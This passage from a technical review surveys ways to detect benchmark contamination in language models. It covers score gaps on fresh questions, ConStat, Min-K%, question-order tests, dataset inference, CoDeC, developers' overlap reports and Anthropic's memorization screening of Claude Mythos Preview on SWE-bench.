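Zhang and Stadie did find a jump for GPT-5.5 at its cutoff of December 2025. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09 (0.3 squared). Compared with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known, GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at the cutoff. This estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it, and a comparison with two other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034 that was not significant. A jump also doesn't directly measure how much scores are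 inflated. When Zhang and Stadie planted the outcomes in the training data themselves, the jump was about twice the true effect.

The same method found clearer signs of exposure in older models. On *LiveCodeBench* problems, GPT-4o's score fell 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points relative to other models at their own cutoffs, and neither showed a significant jump at any other date tested. The forecasting tests could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.11, so their negative results don't rule out exposure in the newer models.

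All these comparisons also depend on the stated cutoff, which may describe only the first stage of training. Google gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a cutoff of January 2025 but released it in February 2026. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that post-training could therefore have included problems from the July 2025 physics olympiad. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the first-stage data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

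Using only questions published after a model's release is safer, but leaves few to choose from. Some current models have training data up to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of new tasks.

### Using other models to correct for difficulty

The human checks on GSM1k showed that the two tests were about equally hard for people, but the tests may not be equally hard for models. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) therefore use other models to measure difficulty. They also criticize GSM1k for lacking a statistical test, and think slight differences between the two tests might explain some of the score gaps.

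ConStat starts by running about 20 reference models on both the original test and a new one. It ranks the scores on each test and matches them by rank, so that the median score on the new test corresponds to the median on the original. A smooth curve through these pairs, H, converts any score on the new test into the expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is then

δ = S − H(n)

In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the new test and 72% on the original. The original is much harder, and the reference models suggest that a model scoring 60% on the new test should get only 37% on it. The estimate is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points, rather than the 12-point difference between the model's two scores. ConStat also repeats the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models to see how much the estimate depends on which ones the evaluator chose.

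To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 70 copies of two small models on test questions or rewordings of them, and discarded nine failed runs. Using new questions of the same kind, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of the remaining models. Its estimates closely followed the true effect, which they measured by training on only half of each benchmark (r² = 0.94). As with the checks on recall probes, the researchers tested these models soon after training, when the effect of exposure is easiest to see.

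In 2024, ConStat estimated that inflation accounted for about 8 points of Mistral-7B's 39% on GSM8K, and a similar amount of Llama 3 70B's 69% on ARC, a science test. When the team only reworded the questions, none of the reference models did significantly worse than expected, so the models' trouble with new questions was probably not due to wording alone.

The correction removes differences in difficulty that affect all models alike, but not those specific to one model. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, their estimate for Phi-2 was 39 points, but they don't attribute all of it to memorization. GSM8K lets a model work through a problem in writing, while their version of MathQA required it to choose an option immediately, which probably put Phi-2 at a particular disadvantage.

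The reference models may have seen the test too. In that case, the expected score is too high, and ConStat measures only how much more the tested model's score is inflated than theirs. ConStat also has little data for estimating the expected score when a new frontier model outscores every reference model. Because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, the results for GPT-4 Turbo would be unreliable.

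### Why a gap does not show presence

Dekoninck and colleagues call any performance that does not generalize "contamination", whatever caused it. Measuring this is a reasonable way to check whether a score can be trusted, but it doesn't show whether the test was in the training data. A developer might have trained on thousands of similar problems, or built several versions of a model and released the one with the best benchmark score. Either can create a gap between scores on familiar and new questions, even if the model never saw any test questions. An evaluator who calls the whole gap inflation is assuming that exposure to the test caused it.

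Math-Shepherd, which is based on a Mistral model, had one of the largest gaps between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores, but there was little sign in its token probabilities that it had seen GSM8K's text. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that its training, which rewarded correct steps in a solution, passed on the reasoning for GSM8K problems without the problems themselves.

Equal scores don't show that the test was absent from the training data either. The developers of Llemma, a family of open mathematics models, reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet Llemma did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral took special care with the data for that one model. They think it more likely that Mistral Large was good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not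 it had seen the old ones.

### Who can see a held-out set

Once an evaluator publishes a new test, later models can train on it. A held-out set avoids this because the evaluator keeps the questions from the public and the model's developer. The evaluator most needs to keep them from people who choose training data, write training examples or decide which version of a model to release. A question writer who also works for a developer could share the questions or write very similar ones for training.

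FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems from Epoch AI, was only partly held out. OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and received nearly all of them with their solutions. For about 50, Epoch gave OpenAI the problems but kept the solutions. Many people learned of the arrangement only after OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but an outsider with only API access cannot check this. Even a developer that keeps such a promise could use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

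Epoch can compare a model's accuracy on the 50 held-out problems with its accuracy on the other 250. For a model that solves about 40%, the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison would reveal only very large score inflation. Models from companies that never received the problems can serve as controls, because they should also do worse on the held-out problems if those are harder. But because OpenAI had the text of the held-out problems, it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

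Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks from other open-source projects, and 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Keeping a task secret offers limited protection against memorization if the project is open source, because the code and the human fix are still online. The startups' code gives better protection, unless their programmers have shared it with an AI company, such as by using a coding assistant under terms that allow training.

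When Scale introduced the benchmark in September 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the startup tasks. The 8-point gap doesn't establish that the public score is inflated, because the startups' code may be harder to work with. To find out, someone would need to match the two sets for difficulty, as with GSM8K and GSM1k.

Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that unless the evaluator shares the questions with a trustworthy third party, everyone else has to rely on one organization's judgment that the test is sound. Scale, for example, also sells training data to the companies whose models it tests.

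### Sending held-out questions through an API

Even a private test reaches the developer as soon as the evaluator runs it through the developer's API. Terms that rule out training on customers' data reduce the risk of exposure, but the developer may still store the questions for a while, for example to check for misuse.

Under a no-retention agreement, the company promises to delete the questions and responses after processing them. If it does, nobody can add them to a training set later, even if the company changes its terms. But the evaluator usually cannot confirm the deletion, and the agreement covers only the company that signed it. If the evaluator uses another company's model to mark the answers, that company also receives the questions, often with the correct answers attached.

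Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k through APIs to test proprietary models. They thought developers were unlikely to train on it, but withheld a small number of finished problems in case they were wrong. If a later model does much better on the sent problems than on the withheld ones, the sent problems may have leaked. This check works only while the withheld problems stay secret, and running it through the same API exposes them too. To avoid sending the developer anything, an evaluator needs to run a copy of the model on computers the developer cannot monitor.

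## Inferring exposure from token probabilities

An evaluator can see token probabilities with a copy of the model or an API that returns them. Training on a text tends to raise the probabilities a model gives to that text's tokens, so they may show signs of exposure even when the model cannot write the text out.

Membership inference is guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Even a perfect method would show only that the text was in the data. The main difficulty is that a model can assign high probability to a text it never saw, for example because the text uses common words or a familiar format. Evaluators therefore need something to compare the probability with, and the main tests differ mostly in what they use.

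### Min-K% and the least likely words

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, a test that ignores most of the text. An unseen text usually contains a few words that a model finds very unlikely, such as an odd name or number. If the model has trained on the text, even these words should be less surprising. The test has four steps:

1. Get the probability of each token in the text, given the tokens before it.
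2. Keep only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. Treat the text as seen if the average is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and k is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.002, the average logarithm is −6.6. If training on the sentence had raised them to 0.05 and 0.1, the average would be −2.6.

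Researchers usually rate such tests by AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect test scores 100%. Min-K% improved on the best earlier method by 7.4% in AUC on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia event pages assembled by the researchers who introduced Min-K%.

WikiMIA labels pages by date, according to *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a newer test of this kind. Older pages count as training data and newer ones don't. But a page about a recent event may also contain names and facts that appear nowhere in the model's training data, which would make the page less predictable whether or not the model had memorized the older ones. Comparisons of questions from before and after a training cutoff have the same problem.

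*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% also tends to classify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for this by comparing each token's probability with those of the other possible tokens at that position, which requires the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary.

### Matching the seen and unseen texts

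Membership inference looks much weaker when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. All had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they knew which texts the models had seen. Existing methods barely beat random guessing in most settings.

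Duan and colleagues give two reasons. The models made few passes over a very large dataset, so a single text left little trace. Seen and unseen text are also hard to separate, because a passage that was never in the training data may share many phrases with passages that were. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers, ran their own experiments, and also found results close to guessing on pretraining data.

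*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov et al., 2025) tried one of the strongest known tests of exposure. The test trains many reference models to learn how a text's probability changes when a model has seen it. It worked on models with up to a billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outside evaluator could not afford to train many copies of a frontier model and would rarely have the data to do it.

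A simple check for a bad comparison is to see whether a classifier that reads only the texts, without querying the model, can tell the seen texts from the unseen ones. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran this check on six experiments whose seen and unseen texts came from different collections. The classifier's AUC was about 0.95, so a membership test that scored 0.95 on the same texts would have shown nothing about the model's training.

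These results mostly concern texts that appeared only a few times in a long training run. A benchmark with many copies online, or one in the post-training data, should leave a stronger trace. But an evaluator of a closed model doesn't know which situation applies.

### The question-order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) avoids the need for unseen questions by comparing a benchmark's original question order with shuffled versions. Public benchmarks usually come as a file with the questions in a fixed, often arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one, but a model trained on the file might, because it may have learned which question follows which.

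The evaluator joins the questions in their published order and computes the probability that the model gives to the whole text. They then shuffle the questions many times and do the same for each shuffled version. If b of N shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

If a model assigns the published order of a benchmark's questions a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled orders, then p = 1/100. If the model never saw the benchmark and the published order is arbitrary, that order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. An evaluator who reports exposure only when it ranks first will therefore be wrong in exactly 1% of such cases. This error rate holds for any model and any difficulty of question, and no other test that uses token probabilities has so strong a guarantee.

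The guarantee fails if the order of the questions isn't arbitrary. A file might number its questions, group them by topic or put near-duplicates next to each other, and a model could assign such an order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 test files had a non-arbitrary order. Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption of arbitrary order holds for coding and reasoning tasks. Benchmark creators could solve the problem by randomly shuffling their questions before publication and announcing it, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

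The basic test is also slow when an evaluator wants very strong evidence, because a p-value of one in a billion takes about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues developed a second version that divides the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles the questions within each block. For each block, it measures how much higher the model's log-probability is for the published order than for the shuffled orders on average. A t-test then checks whether the mean difference across blocks is greater than zero. This version's false-positive rate is only approximately guaranteed, but it can produce tiny p-values from a few dozen shuffles per block.

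To see how much exposure the test needs, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets:

| Copies of each test set | Test sets | Detected at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

In another experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets with as few as two copies, and the detection threshold was around four. For one set with ten copies, the basic version gave a p-value of 0.009, the lowest possible with the number of shuffles used, while the version with blocks gave about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

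Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on public benchmarks and found little evidence of exposure. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science benchmark ARC-Easy. They treat this as borderline, since running many tests will produce a few low values by chance. Llama 2 and Mistral also had low values for MMLU, but only after the team removed suspect files by a rule of thumb, so the test's guarantee no longer holds for those results.

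The test detects only one kind of exposure, in which a model trains on the questions word for word and in the published order. It would miss questions that a developer mixed into post-training data as separate examples in random order, because the model would have no sequence to learn. It would also miss semantic duplicates and the source material behind a benchmark. A low p-value is strong evidence that a model trained on the file, but a high one does not rule out most kinds of exposure.

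### Pooling weak signals

A signal too weak to classify one text can still be useful when an evaluator has hundreds of texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models, but only with multiple documents.

Averaging over many texts can reveal a difference that is too small to detect from one text. Suppose seen texts score 0.1 standard deviations higher than unseen ones on average, so that one score is almost no help in judging whether a text was seen. If an evaluator compares 100 texts of each kind, the expected difference is only 0.7 times its standard error, and noise can easily hide it. With 1,000 of each kind, it is 2.2 times its standard error, which is usually enough to detect.

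*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines membership scores to test whether a model trained on a whole dataset. The evaluator needs the suspect dataset and a second set of texts that the model has certainly not seen. They compute several membership scores for every text, including Min-K%, and use part of each set to learn which combination of scores best separates the two. They then apply that combination to the remaining texts and test whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the unseen ones do. In the original version, a p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection.

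However, averaging magnifies every difference between the two sets, not only those due to training. If the unseen questions score 0.1 standard deviations lower because they are slightly longer or harder, the test will give the same result as it would for real exposure. So the unseen set has to be a random draw from the same source as the suspect set.

For most existing benchmarks, no such set exists. A newly written counterpart like GSM1k comes close, but the t-test could detect differences too subtle for human annotators to notice. The best solution is for benchmark creators to set aside a random share of their questions before publishing the rest. They would need to set aside many, since a recent evaluation used 250 texts from each set to learn the combination and at least 1,000 for the final test.

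*LLM Dataset Inference* also assumes more access than an ordinary customer might have. It describes a dispute between a writer and a developer in which a trusted third party, such as law enforcement, obtains the token probabilities and runs the test. Benchmark creators could use a similar arrangement to avoid giving their unpublished questions to the developer.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to replace real unseen texts with artificial ones. The evaluator cuts the suspect texts into snippets, trains a small language model on some of them, and uses it to generate new endings for the others. The real endings then serve as the suspect set and the artificial ones as the unseen set. Because artificial text is often recognizable, the evaluator trains two classifiers to tell real endings from artificial ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the membership scores. If the second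 classifier performs significantly better, the evaluator counts this as evidence that the evaluated model was trained on the real endings.

### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) tests how examples from a dataset affect a model's predictions. If the model was not trained on the dataset, seeing one item usually helps it predict the next, because it picks up the format and vocabulary. If it was, the example adds little and may even interfere with what the model has memorized.

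*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures contamination with the CoDeC score, the percentage of a dataset's items that become less probable when the model sees another item from the same dataset first. For each item, the method compares the average log probability of its tokens with and without another randomly chosen item in front of it. It leaves out the first ten tokens, where the switch from one text to another could distort the result. If 430 of 500 items become less probable, the score is 86%.

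Zawalski and colleagues suggest treating CoDeC scores above 80% as a sign that a model may have trained on the dataset. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because most unseen datasets score below 20% but some reach 60%. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. In their main experiment, CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

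That AUC was measured on a much easier task than evaluators usually face. The seen datasets were parts of the models' training data, and the unseen ones were different datasets that appeared after the models' cutoffs. Telling Wikipedia from a new benchmark is easier than telling which half of a benchmark a model trained on.

CoDeC may not be able to make the second distinction. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They say that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data, because training on similar or synthetic questions can have the same effect. CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a type of question, which is still useful to know because such familiarity can raise a benchmark score, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

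### How three tests did in 335 trials

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC under more realistic conditions. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of which had gone through post-training, and datasets about the size of a benchmark. In 335 trials with a known answer, the tests were right 201 times, or 60%. Adding up the results by method gives:

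| Models | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

OLMo 2 had trained on only one of the six benchmark portions, the training questions of GSM8K, so a test that always answered "not seen" would have been right in 15 of 18 trials. None of the three methods clearly did better.

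LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pile, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. It raised no false alarms there and missed only the web text from Common Crawl. On OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues had to compare each benchmark's training questions with its test questions, as an outside evaluator probably would. The method flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained only on GSM8K's. The researchers think it was picking up differences in style or difficulty between the training and test questions.

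The method also missed real exposure in all seven medical models, which had trained on the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. A positive result might therefore come from a poor match between the two sets, and a negative one might only mean that the signal was weak.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trained its small language model on too little text, about 2,000 documents, so a classifier could easily recognize the endings the model wrote as artificial. For Common Crawl, the classifier that read only the text already had an AUC of 0.88, so the membership scores could add little. The method missed all 16 cases of real exposure in the Pile trials. When the researchers repeated those trials with artificial text from a generator trained on nearly all the data, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but no ordinary benchmark contains that much text.

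CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, seen or unseen, and so got exactly half of those trials right. That fits the MMLU result, and it is a little unfair to count this against the method, since its inventors don't claim it can tell the two apart. The OLMo 2 results are harder to excuse. For the 7-billion-parameter version, CoDeC flagged the GSM8K questions that the model hadn't trained on and missed the ones that it had. Its scores also fell as the models got larger, which is worrying for its use on frontier models.

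Zarzecki and colleagues also tried the methods on models whose training data is secret. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions, and it had lower CoDeC scores than the others. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions. The comparison between families is suggestive, but LLM Dataset Inference also missed MedQA in all seven medical models, including two versions of Google's MedGemma. Its failure to flag a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it.

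### What a negative result is worth

As with recall probes, a negative result may only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab and colleagues work out how much exposure a test could have missed. Their calculation needs two numbers:

- e is how well the test separates seen questions from clean ones. It is the difference between their average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores.
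- m is the number of questions tested. Several rewordings of one question still count as one.

If only some of the questions are exposed, the clean ones dilute the signal. With an exposed share a, the benchmark's average score shifts by a·e standard deviations, while the random error in that average is 1/√m. The smallest share that the test can reliably detect is therefore about

a = 2.486 / (e√m)

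Here "reliably" means the test detects exposure 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.841, which sets the detection rate.

For a benchmark with 500 questions and a test with e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share of exposed questions is about 22%. The example at the start, with 20% of 500 questions exposed, is just below that. Reliably detecting a share of 5% would take about 9,900 questions, far more than most benchmarks have.

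The same approximation shows how much an evaluator should learn from a negative result. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a given share of the 500 questions is exposed, and that otherwise none are:

| Share exposed | Chance that the test detects it | Chance of exposure after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 10% | 30% | 42% |
| 20% | 72% | 23% |
| 30% | 96% | 4% |

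A negative result is therefore good evidence against exposure of 30% of the questions but almost no evidence against exposure of 5%. These figures are optimistic because they require the evaluator to know exactly how clean questions score. If the evaluator has to estimate this from 500 clean questions, the smallest detectable share of exposed questions rises from 22% to 31%.

The value of e depends heavily on how the exposure happened. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and held back another 200 for comparison. In their first experiments, the best test had an e of 0.74 when the model had seen the exact text and 0.34 when it had seen a version with the words shuffled. With 500 questions, those values correspond to smallest detectable shares of 15% and 33%.

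When the model had seen only the answers, the difference e was 0.15. A control model that the team trained for just as long without any of the questions showed the same small difference, so something other than exposure had caused it. If seeing only the answers doesn't change the probabilities, testing more questions won't reveal that exposure.

Shihab and colleagues warn that their formula failed when they used it to choose sample sizes. In nine experiments that passed their checks, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance ranged from 1% to 74%. They suspect that the formula's approximation breaks down in small samples. It came closer in three runs where it gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 items. The test reached an 80% chance of detection with 256 items in one of those runs and 512 in the other two. The figures of 22% and 9,900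 are best read as rough and probably optimistic.

A more reliable way to choose the sample size is to take scores from questions known to be seen or clean, mix them in the suspected proportion, and run the actual test on many such mixtures. In eight of the nine experiments, sample sizes chosen this way gave detection rates between 79% and 92%. In the ninth, the simulated detection rate never reached 80%, so this method produced no sample size, whereas the formula had given a sample size of 22 items, with which the test detected almost nothing.

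Both approaches need seen and clean questions that match the benchmark, which an outsider usually can't get for a closed model. Without them, the evaluator doesn't know e, so can't estimate what share of exposed questions the test would have missed. Using e from an open model with public training data requires assuming that the two models memorize to the same degree. Developers can also train away the signals these tests measure, so if a developer has a reason to hide exposure, a negative result is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed.

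### What APIs and weights allow

To run any of these tests directly, an evaluator needs an API that reports probabilities for text they supply, not only for the words the model writes. Min-K%++ also needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes that closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide these. Access to probabilities also varies between models and interfaces and can change, so an evaluator has to check the exact version they plan to audit. The models with secret training data in Zarzecki and colleagues' study, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, avoid this problem because their weights can all be downloaded.

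Researchers have proposed ways around missing probabilities, each with a cost:

- Zawalski and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities for CoDeC by querying a model repeatedly and counting its answers, which adds noise.
- *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trains the model further on part of the suspect dataset and checks how much its output changes on the rest. Datasets that the model had already trained on produced larger changes. Through a developer's API, this would mean handing over part of the benchmark as training data.
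- *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only text output, but does not work if the model trained on less than half of the dataset. It would miss the 20% in the example.

An evaluator with the weights can compute any of these probabilities and can also read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracks how answers to mathematics problems with numerical answers form by converting each layer's activations into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. The model tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers on problems that it seemed to have memorized.

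He and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize this pattern, and it handled rewording better than recall-based tests did. On reworded problems, it flagged 63.1% of the items Qwen-2.5-7B had memorized, against 16.7% for a completion test, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. When they translated the problems into French, it flagged only 20.0% of the memorized items.

The researchers did not know what Qwen had trained on, so they counted a problem as memorized if the model could complete its text exactly. They took the clean problems from other, mostly newer collections. The classifier could therefore have learned differences between the collections, or between easy and hard problems. A model might also settle early on an answer when it finds the problem easy.

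A second experiment addresses this objection by testing the same problems before and after training. The classifier flagged 2.2% of them before training and 45.1% after the team had trained the model on them for 32 passes, using the largest number of adjustable parameters they tried. Exposure therefore seems to change the pattern, but the classifier still missed more than half of the problems, even though the model could now complete 78.5% of them word for word.

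## Overlap figures that developers report

A developer can search its own training data for test questions instead of inferring exposure from a model's answers or token probabilities. Outside evaluators can't search the training data of most models, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes about its search.

### A survey of 30 developers

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang and colleagues checked what 30 developers had disclosed about their flagship models as of September 2024. A developer passed if its training data was public, because anyone could then measure the overlap. A developer with private data passed if it clearly described its method and reported overlap for the public benchmarks on which it published scores. Filtering test questions out of the training data could count as reporting zero overlap.

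Nine developers passed. Ai2, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode had published their training data, while OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer had published their methods and results. Three of the nine passed only after the researchers contacted them. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers found no analysis from the other 20, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Mistral.

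Zhang and colleagues did not grade the methods, so a pass doesn't mean that a developer's figures were reliable. For example, GPT-4 passed, but they also use it to illustrate an unreliable claim. OpenAI had reported no contamination on its Codeforces problems, but Horace He's results on old and recent problems suggested otherwise.

### How the matching rule changes the figure

Developers usually measure overlap by searching the training text for strings from the test, but they use different rules for what counts as a match. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any appeared in the training data. If a 200-character question shares only a 60-character stock phrase with the training data, each random string has about a 7% chance of falling inside that phrase, so the check would flag the question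 about 20% of the time. The check would miss a copied question with at least one change in every 50-character stretch.

For Llama 3.1, Meta looked for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in the training data and flagged a question if these runs covered a large enough share of its tokens. Meta set the threshold separately for each benchmark, choosing the one that gave the largest significant estimate of how much exposure had raised the score. Flagged shares are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks, such as the 52% for Natural Questions with the share for HellaSwag. On MMLU and HumanEval, the method flagged so many questions that Meta could not estimate the effect of exposure on the score.

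Many short matches are common phrases. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile for text from HumanEval, one match was a list pairing the words "zero" to "nine" with their digits. A match for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, was a 14-word phrase about which option could be "a complete and accurate list". The LSAT match suggests the Pile contains LSAT questions or similar material, but doesn't show which questions.

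To see how much the rule matters, imagine a benchmark of 500 questions with 40 words each:

- 50 are in the training data word for word.
- 50 are there with the twentieth word changed.
- 50 are there only in translation.
- 100 share a 14-word stock phrase with the training data but are otherwise new.
- 250 have no wording in common with it.

The model has seen 150 of the questions in some form, so the true share is 30%. The developer could report any of these figures:

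| Rule for flagging a question | Questions flagged | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Any 8 consecutive words match | 200 | 40% |
| Any 15 consecutive words match | 100 | 20% |
| Any 30 consecutive words match | 50 | 10% |
| 8-word matches cover at least 30% of the question | 200 | 40% |
| 8-word matches cover at least 80% of the question | 100 | 20% |

The rules that give 40% flag 100 questions that the model never saw, and all five rules miss the translations.

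Filtering the training data has the same weakness. If the developer deletes every document that shares 30 consecutive words with a test question, a second search with the same rule will find no overlap, even though 100 of the questions remain in the data, translated or with one word changed.

Semantic duplicates are even harder to find, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with Olmo's data. They also distinguish two sources of improvement on a question, which are training on its own duplicates and training on duplicates of *other* questions in the same benchmark. An overlap figure can reflect only the first, because it counts a question as exposed only if that question has a match.

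Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and the survey covered only benchmarks with published scores, so a developer could avoid a bad overlap figure by leaving out the benchmark. An overlap figure may also omit some of the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that public reports often don't distinguish between the stages of training, and that developers may not keep good records of the distinction themselves.

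### How Anthropic screened Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had filtered the model's training data but still saw signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. On one problem, the model worked out and tested its own fix, then at the end reproduced the exact helper functions from the gold patch, the benchmark's reference solution.

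To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic screened the patches in four steps:

1. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch came from memory. Its evidence included distinctive comments and exact copying of code that could have been written differently. Its instructions were to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
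2. A simpler check looked for long stretches of comments copied from the gold patch.
3. Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by every model in the comparison, and marked a problem as suspect if either check flagged any attempt.
4. It removed suspect problems and recalculated the scores, repeating this for thresholds across the whole range of probabilities.

With all problems included, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. Screening at a threshold of 0.7 removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced these leads by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement. The results support this for most of the improvement, provided the screening caught most of the memorized patches. But if the 3.5-point drop was on Multilingual, it would be more than a third of the lead there.

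Mythos Preview's own score stayed roughly level as Anthropic removed suspect problems, while the scores of the older models rose. A level score doesn't mean there was no inflation, because the suspect problems may have been unusually hard. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, 50 of them hard ones that a newer model has memorized. It solves 45 of these, but would have solved only 20 without exposure. It also solves 405 of the other 450. An older model that has memorized nothing solves 20 of the hard problems and 360 of the others:

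| | All 500 problems | Without the 50 suspect problems | All 500, if neither model had memorized any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Older model | 76% | 80% | 76% |
| Lead | 14 points | 10 points | 9 points |

The newer model's score is inflated by 5 points, and removing the suspect problems doesn't change it. Removing them does cut its lead over the older model from 14 points to 10, close to the true 9. Anthropic acknowledges that its results fit this pattern and that Mythos Preview memorized some of the harder problems. Anthropic's screening is therefore better evidence about how much Mythos Preview improved over Opus 4.6 than about how much of its 93.9% score on Verified is inflation.

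If the suspect questions are easy, removing them instead makes inflation look larger than it is, as in the earlier example where 2 points of inflation looked like 5.

Anthropic also emphasizes that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, but this is weak evidence by itself. If a newer model solves everything an older one does, plus some problems it has memorized, it can't fall behind no matter which problems an evaluator removes. In *anthropic-error*, GitHub user kmdupr33 simulated a newer model of this kind, whose additional solutions tended to look more like memorization. With the numbers in that script and Anthropic's rule for removing problems, the expected lead falls from 10 points on the full benchmark to about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7. Anthropic's leads shrank by a smaller proportion, which is more reassuring than the fact that they remained.

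Anthropic says that its detectors are imperfect but gives no error rates for them. It could measure those rates by running the detectors on patches from a model it had deliberately trained on some of the solutions. Comparing code with the gold patch will also miss some memorization, because a model can remember what a fix does and implement it with different code.

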